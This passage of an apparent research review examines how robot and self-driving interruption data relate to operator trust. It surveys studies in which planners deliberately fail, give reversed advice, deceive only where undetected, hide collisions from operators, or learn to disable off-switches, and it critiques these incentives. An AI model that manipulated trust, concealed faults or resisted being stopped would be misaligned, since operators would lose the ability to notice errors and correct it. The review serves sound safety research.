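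The same problem affects a falling rate. If fleet A's interruptions drop from nine to six per 1,000 km, its vehicles may have improved and now cause 6.7 hazards, of which operators still catch 90 per cent. Missed hazards would then fall from 1 to 0.7. Or the vehicles may still cause 10 hazards while the operators, less attentive after months of uneventful driving, catch only 60 per cent. Missed hazards would then rise from 1 to 4.

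A rising rate is just as hard to interpret. Nuro reported 103 disengagements over 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 over 157,561 miles in 2025, so its rate roughly tripled. Consumer Watchdog presents this as a sharp decline in performance. That may be right, but harder routes or stricter instructions to drivers would also raise the rate.

Routes change from year to year. Among California disengagements with a listed type of road, about 60 per cent happened on ordinary streets in 2022 and 24 per cent in 2023. The rate of takeovers per mile also depends on the share of miles driven with a safety driver aboard. Of the 4,498,066 test miles in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), vehicles covered 552,895 without one. Including these miles lowers the rate, because no driver is there to take over.

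### Finding the hazards that operators miss

Takeovers can become less frequent because the robot has improved or because its operator has become less watchful. To distinguish between the two, researchers need data on hazards that didn't lead to an interruption, such as near misses. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking during tests on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. If takeovers fall while hard braking stays the same or rises, less watchful operators become a more likely explanation.

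Braking data can miss hazards, though. A driver who takes over early may prevent the hard braking that would have revealed the hazard. If the vehicle cuts in front of a cyclist who swerves out of the way, it may not brake at all. A vehicle that fails to brake when it should could also score well on this measure, unless it then crashes.

Reviewers could instead watch recordings of drives that nobody interrupted. In 10,000 km of driving, fleet A would have about 10 missed hazards and fleet B about 90. Even if reviewers found only half, the difference between 5 and 45 would be clear. They should choose the recordings at random, because a sample of drives with complaints or crashes would exaggerate the number of missed hazards.

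A program that flags hazards independently of the operator could estimate c directly. If it found 60 per cent of hazards, then over 10,000 km it would flag 60 in fleet A and 108 in fleet B, and the operators would have caught 54 of these in each fleet. That is 90 per cent of the flagged hazards in A and 50 per cent in B, which are the correct values of c even though the program misses many hazards. Dividing each fleet's 90 interruptions by its value of c gives 100 hazards in A and 180 in B. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, from the overlap between two separate counts.

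This works only if the program can identify a hazard before the takeover removes it, and the hazards it finds are no easier for people to notice than the rest. If both the program and the operators mainly catch obvious hazards, the estimate of c will be too high. Needless takeovers must also be subtracted from the count before dividing. Waymo's simulations are meant to identify needless takeovers, but because they start from actual takeovers, they can't reveal hazards that the driver missed.

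### Trust in the field records

California's reports have no field for trust. Zhang (2021), in a thesis on takeovers, names discomfort and distrust as reasons drivers take control, but as background rather than a measured result. The records show when reliance ended and sometimes why, but a researcher who wanted to link takeovers to trust would also have to survey the drivers, as the laboratory studies did.

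Test drivers' takeovers are also poor evidence of trust because the drivers follow instructions. Khan and colleagues report that companies told them to disengage whenever they had any doubt. Suppose that under this rule, a driver with low trust takes over in 60 per cent of awkward situations and a driver with high trust in 50 per cent. A takeover would then raise the probability of low trust from 0.5 to only 0.55, compared with 0.86 in the first example, where a trusting operator stopped 10 per cent of drives. An owner's takeovers would be better evidence of trust, because an owner can ignore the car's mistakes without breaking a company rule.

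The letters from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla describe using records of remote sessions to improve the service, which requires no estimate of operators' trust. They don't describe any vehicle that estimates this trust and drives differently as a result, but Markey didn't ask about this, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such vehicle exists.

Some deployed cars respond to the state of the person supervising them. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes automation that monitors its human operators and switches itself off when it detects too little vigilance. Such automation estimates attention rather than trust, since a driver may look away because they trust the car or because they are tired. The 2014 robot kept its behaviour when nobody interrupted, whereas the automation in these cars can switch off because the driver is passive.

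## Theory and simulation: robots that are rewarded for avoiding interruptions

A robot rewarded for being interrupted less can earn the reward by performing better, by gaining trust that its performance doesn't justify, or by making its faults harder to notice. The number of interruptions doesn't distinguish these, just as a falling takeover rate doesn't show that a fleet has improved. A robot can sometimes keep unearned trust through what it says. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), high trust survived a failure 88 per cent of the time when the delivery robot denied responsibility.

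RLIF, the learning method that gives a reward of −1 to the action before each interruption, has this weakness because its only objective is to avoid interruptions. The 2014 vehicle has it too, because it would accept scraping obstacles as long as the operator couldn't see them.

### Failing on purpose

A planner can also gain reward by lowering the operator's trust. Chen and colleagues found this in simulation when they gave their table-clearing robot a 90 per cent chance of dropping the wine glass and allowed it to fail deliberately with any object. They also cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

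The robot takes the can first to find out how much the operator trusts it. If the operator steps in, trust is probably low already, and the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the operator lets it take the can, trust is probably high. The robot then fails with the bottles on purpose and reaches for the glass last, when the operator is more likely to stop it.

An allowed attempt at the glass still loses 7.8 points on average, while failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9. The plan therefore increases the expected reward if it makes the operator at least 12 percentage points less likely to allow the attempt. With bottles worth their original 1 point, the reduction would have to be at least 38 percentage points, which may be why Chen and colleagues lowered the reward for bottles.

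They compared this policy with one that maximises trust. The trust-maximising robot takes the glass first, when the operator is most likely to step in before seeing a failure and when a failure would do the least damage to trust. In 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the performance-maximising one averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising one −1.65. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about 0.06 standard deviations based on the reported test statistic.

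The argument for deliberate failure is that this robot arm can't speak, and dropping a bottle warns the operator about the glass with a smaller loss than dropping the glass itself. But a robot that can request assistance has a better option. If the arm left the glass to the operator, its score could never fall below zero, because the glass is the only object it drops by accident. A warning light might achieve much the same.

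Deliberate failure also misleads the operator. It corrects their trust in the robot's handling of glasses by making them doubt its handling of bottles, which is good. This doubt may last. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that failures in construction-style tasks sharply reduced trust, and that the robot's expressions afterwards only partly restored people's confidence in its abilities. Participants became less willing to give the robot work again after as few as two errors, and the table-clearing plan uses three.

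Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them. Someone who discovered that the failures were deliberate might stop trusting the robot's successes as well, and the model has no term for that. The researchers never tested deliberate failure on people.

### Profiting from distrust

In the trust-POMDP, low trust is useful only when the robot is likely to fail. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a case where low trust helps even a capable robot. In the simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. The robot only gives advice, so a rejected recommendation takes the place of an interruption.

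The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, t. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and decides using an earlier, less accurate report. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose trust, t, is 0.2 and the robot has detected a threat. A reverse-psychology operator wears the gear 20 per cent of the time if the robot recommends it and 80 per cent of the time if the robot advises against it. The robot therefore has as much influence at a trust of 0.2 as at 0.8, and the least influence at 0.5.

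When trust is in the middle of the scale, the robot gains influence fastest by losing trust, because a failure counts twice as much as a success in this model. With 50 units each of good and bad experience, trust is 0.5. One correct recommendation raises it to 60/110, or 0.55, while one wrong recommendation lowers it to 50/120, or 0.42. The planner therefore has an incentive to give wrong advice on purpose. It has no such incentive under the disuse model, because a distrustful operator then relies on poorer information than the robot's.

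To remove the incentive, Guo and colleagues add a trust-seeking term to the reward:

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) × 1(A_k)

Here R_m(k) is the ordinary task reward at site k, and 1(A_k) equals 1 if the robot's advice matched the presence or absence of a threat, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)) falls from about 30 at the first site to 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. For comparison, a wrong decision about the gear lowers the reward by 44 points if there is no threat and 49 if there is one.

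The table gives the average results of 10,000 simulated missions per condition for an accurate robot that assumes reverse psychology. The scores are negative because they count lost time and health.

| Initial trust | Operator's real behaviour | Task reward only: score (final trust) | With trust-seeking term: score (final trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Reverse psychology | −798 (0.60) | −801 (0.63) |
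| 0.67 | Disuse | −716 (0.60) | −698 (0.63) |
| 0.33 | Reverse psychology | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| 0.33 | Disuse | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |

When trust starts high, the extra term loses almost no points. When trust starts low, it loses 65 points if the operator really does the opposite, but gains 46 if the operator merely ignores the robot. It therefore partly protects against a wrong model of the operator.

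Guo and colleagues conclude that the bonus corrects the manipulation, but trust ends at 0.35, barely above its initial 0.33. At that level, a robot that is sure whether there is a threat saves about 15 points per site by reversing its advice. The bonus exceeds this saving only at the first two sites, but trust passes 0.5 only after six correct recommendations in a row. A bonus whose weight faded more slowly might work better, but it would reduce task reward more.

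One advantage of the term is that it rewards the robot for correct advice rather than for being trusted. The team can check the advice once somebody has entered the site, so the robot can't earn the bonus by hiding its mistakes.

All of this depends on the operator continuing to do the opposite without noticing that the robot has adapted. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, but they didn't test whether people respond to robots this way. They also acknowledge that their model of trust mainly considers the robot's ability and leaves out benevolence and integrity, the qualities a manipulative robot would put in doubt.

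*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) limits how much task reward a robot can give up for trust. At each step from state s to state s′, the robot receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function chosen by the designer. Over a whole mission, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first and last values of Φ. Trust lies between 0 and 1, so if Φ is 20 times the operator's trust and there is no discounting, the robot can give up at most 20 points of task reward. It also cannot gain extra reward by repeatedly losing trust and winning it back. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, this method increased trust with little loss in task performance.

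### Deception that stays hidden

Rewarding a robot for being trusted can also teach it to deceive people only when they won't find out. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) trained robots to advise a simulated teammate in the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and says what they are, and the teammate decides whether to challenge. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else thinks. Here, the robot uses it to estimate the teammate's trust.

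One policy maximised only the team's results in the game. A second always added estimated trust, T, to the reward. The third, ToP-ToM, added T only when T was below 0.5. Accuracy in the table is the share of decisions in which the teammate judged the opponent correctly. The last two columns count the times the robot led a distrustful teammate to the decision it was aiming for by advising the opposite.

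| Policy | Accuracy, low trust | Accuracy, high trust | Accuracy, overall | Reversed advice, opponent cheating | Reversed advice, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Team results only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 3,484 | 454 |
| Trust always added | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 192 | 1,468 |

When the opponent is cheating, reversed advice leads the teammate to challenge, which turns the cards face up and lets the teammate see that the advice was wrong. When the opponent is honest, reversed advice prevents a challenge and the cards stay face down. ToP-ToM more than halved the total number of deceptions, but 88 per cent of the remaining ones were undetectable, compared with 12 per cent for the policy that considered only team results.

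Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance, but it is a concern for an operator who relies on noticing faults. In their simulation, trust changes only when the teammate challenges, so a deception that prevents a challenge does not lower trust, and the reward favours it.

The formula for the reward has another flaw. The bonus equals T while T is below 0.5 and drops to zero above it, so when trust rises from 0.49 to 0.51 the robot loses nearly half a point per decision, the equivalent of about five cards. The accuracies suggest that, as a result, a policy meant to protect trust may have kept it low. An overall accuracy of 0.63 is consistent with 0.42 and 0.72 only if trust was low in about 30 per cent of decisions, compared with roughly one in eight for the policy that always added trust. Yu and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work.

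### Learning as if the stop had not happened

Another approach is to prevent interruptions from influencing what the robot learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it receives no reward. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator wanted the boxes brought in and only meant to keep the robot dry.

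They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. A robot is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns, as two standard methods show:

- Q-learning adds the reward just received to the value of the *best* action available next.
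- Sarsa adds the reward just received to the value of the action the robot *actually* takes next.

Suppose the operator shuts the robot down when it goes outside on wet days. In a simplified version with one decision per trip and no discounting, Q-learning still assigns going outside a value of 1, because carrying a box was the best action available there. Sarsa assigns it 0.5, the average of 1 for the dry days and 0 for the wet ones. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also give a simple repair for Sarsa, using an action drawn from the robot's own policy in place of the one the operator imposed.

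The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite environment in which the robot can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. An operator who always stopped the robot at the same place would prevent this exploration, so the robot must sometimes ignore the button while it is learning. Under one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, it obeys 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99 per cent after 10,000. Those rates would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a real vehicle. They leave open whether the robot could become obedient faster.

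Their result also assumes that the designer has specified the correct reward. The robot then has nothing to learn from being stopped for rain. But if the operator stops a vehicle for scraping a wall and the reward doesn't include scrapes, a safely interruptible vehicle will keep scraping walls.

Later work tested the idea on more learning methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small simulated world in which a robot can disable its off-switch by stepping on a button. The researchers wanted a robot that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, and so has no reason to press the button. Orseau and Armstrong had suggested that a method's response to interruptions depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that this distinction is unreliable,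 because one natural version of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), another version ignores the effect of an interruption on the current action but accounts for later ones, and so tries to disable the off-switch.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different solution, a stop button that switches the robot's inputs to a virtual world. There the robot appears to carry on with its task while the operator moves the real robot elsewhere. Without this change, a simulated robot learned to go out of its way to disable the button, losing only a little of its reward. With the modified button, the robot learns nothing from the interruption, so it has no incentive to disable the button, but also no chance of learning why the operator pressed it.

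### When a robot should accept being stopped

A robot may also accept interruptions because it expects the operator to know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision. The robot has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to the operator, U. It can carry out the plan without consulting the operator, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the operator either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the operator.

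Suppose a vehicle can take a short cut that is worth 10 points with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Taking it at once is worth 4 points on average. If the operator always judges correctly, waiting for the operator's decision is worth 7, because the operator stops the vehicle whenever the short cut is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the operator is fully rational, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad.

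Real operators make mistakes. If this operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e points, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.3. The short cut is also bad with probability 0.3, so in this symmetrical example the vehicle should wait only if the operator is wrong less often than the vehicle would be if it acted at once. A vehicle that is 99 per cent sure that its short cut is good would bypass any operator who is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time.

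For a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next-best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the operator allows a plan of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the operator overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and as the operator's decisions depend more on the plan's value. If the operator's stops are random, the slope is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

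People in the experiments described earlier often stopped robots that would have succeeded, so an argument that assumes a competent operator doesn't always hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot more uncertain, because a more uncertain robot is less useful, especially when it has many options.

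The game also assumes that the off-switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Two later papers relax the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates their preferences, and the robot uses this to estimate how the person values the outcomes. A robot facing a fully rational person again never disables the switch. With a person of limited rationality, uncertainty is necessary to prevent the robot from disabling it, but the paper doesn't claim it is sufficient. The paper leaves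 repeated interaction to future work.

A robot that learns from repeated interruptions becomes less uncertain about what the operator wants, so it has less reason to wait for the operator. A vehicle that has learned from hundreds of stops could be confident enough to bypass the operator even on a street where its estimate of the operator's wishes is wrong.

### Learning from the fault without avoiding the stop

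Orseau and Armstrong's robot has no reason to resist being stopped because stops don't affect what it learns. The robot in the off-switch game accepts being stopped because it expects the operator's decision to be informative. A robot that is supposed to correct its faults needs to learn from stops without having an incentive to avoid them.

One way to achieve this is to use interruptions as evidence and leave them out of the reward. If the operator stops the vehicle after a scrape, the vehicle can raise its estimate of how bad scrapes are and plan to avoid them. Preventing the operator from stopping it wouldn't make scrapes any less bad, so the vehicle would gain nothing. If the vehicle instead loses a point for each stop, it can avoid the penalty equally well by preventing the scrape or by preventing the operator from stopping it.

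An invented example compares the possible objectives. Over 100 drives, the vehicle can drive as usual, drive carefully, or drive as usual but choose routes where the operator sees little. The operator interrupts after every collision they notice. The vehicle loses 5 points for each collision, and 30 points for the time lost by driving carefully.

| | As before | Careful | Concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
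| Collisions | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Collisions noticed, and so interruptions | 18 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Task value | −100 | −50 | −100 |
| Drives that look free of collisions | 82% | 96.4% | 98% |
| Drives that are free of collisions | 80% | 96% | 80% |

Minimising interruptions favours concealment, and so does maximising trust, if trust follows what the operator sees. Maximising task value favours careful driving.

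Aiming for calibrated trust rules out concealment, because concealment leaves a gap of 18 percentage points between how reliable the vehicle looks and how reliable it is. But the gap is only 2 points for the vehicle that drives as before. An operator can have well-calibrated trust in a bad driver, so the robot has to aim for task value as well as calibration. A robot with calibration as its only goal might also fail deliberately.

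Interruptions take up the operator's time. If the robot loses k points for each one, careful driving scores −50 − 3.6k and concealment scores −100 − 2k. Careful driving scores higher until k exceeds about 31, or six times the penalty for a collision. In this example, a designer can safely penalise the robot for interruptions as long as k stays well below 31.

These comparisons assume that the vehicle can register collisions that the operator misses, for example through a bump sensor or a later review of recordings. If it counts a collision only when the operator stops the vehicle, concealment appears to have a task value of −10 and careful driving a task value of −48, so even a robot that maximises task value will learn to hide.
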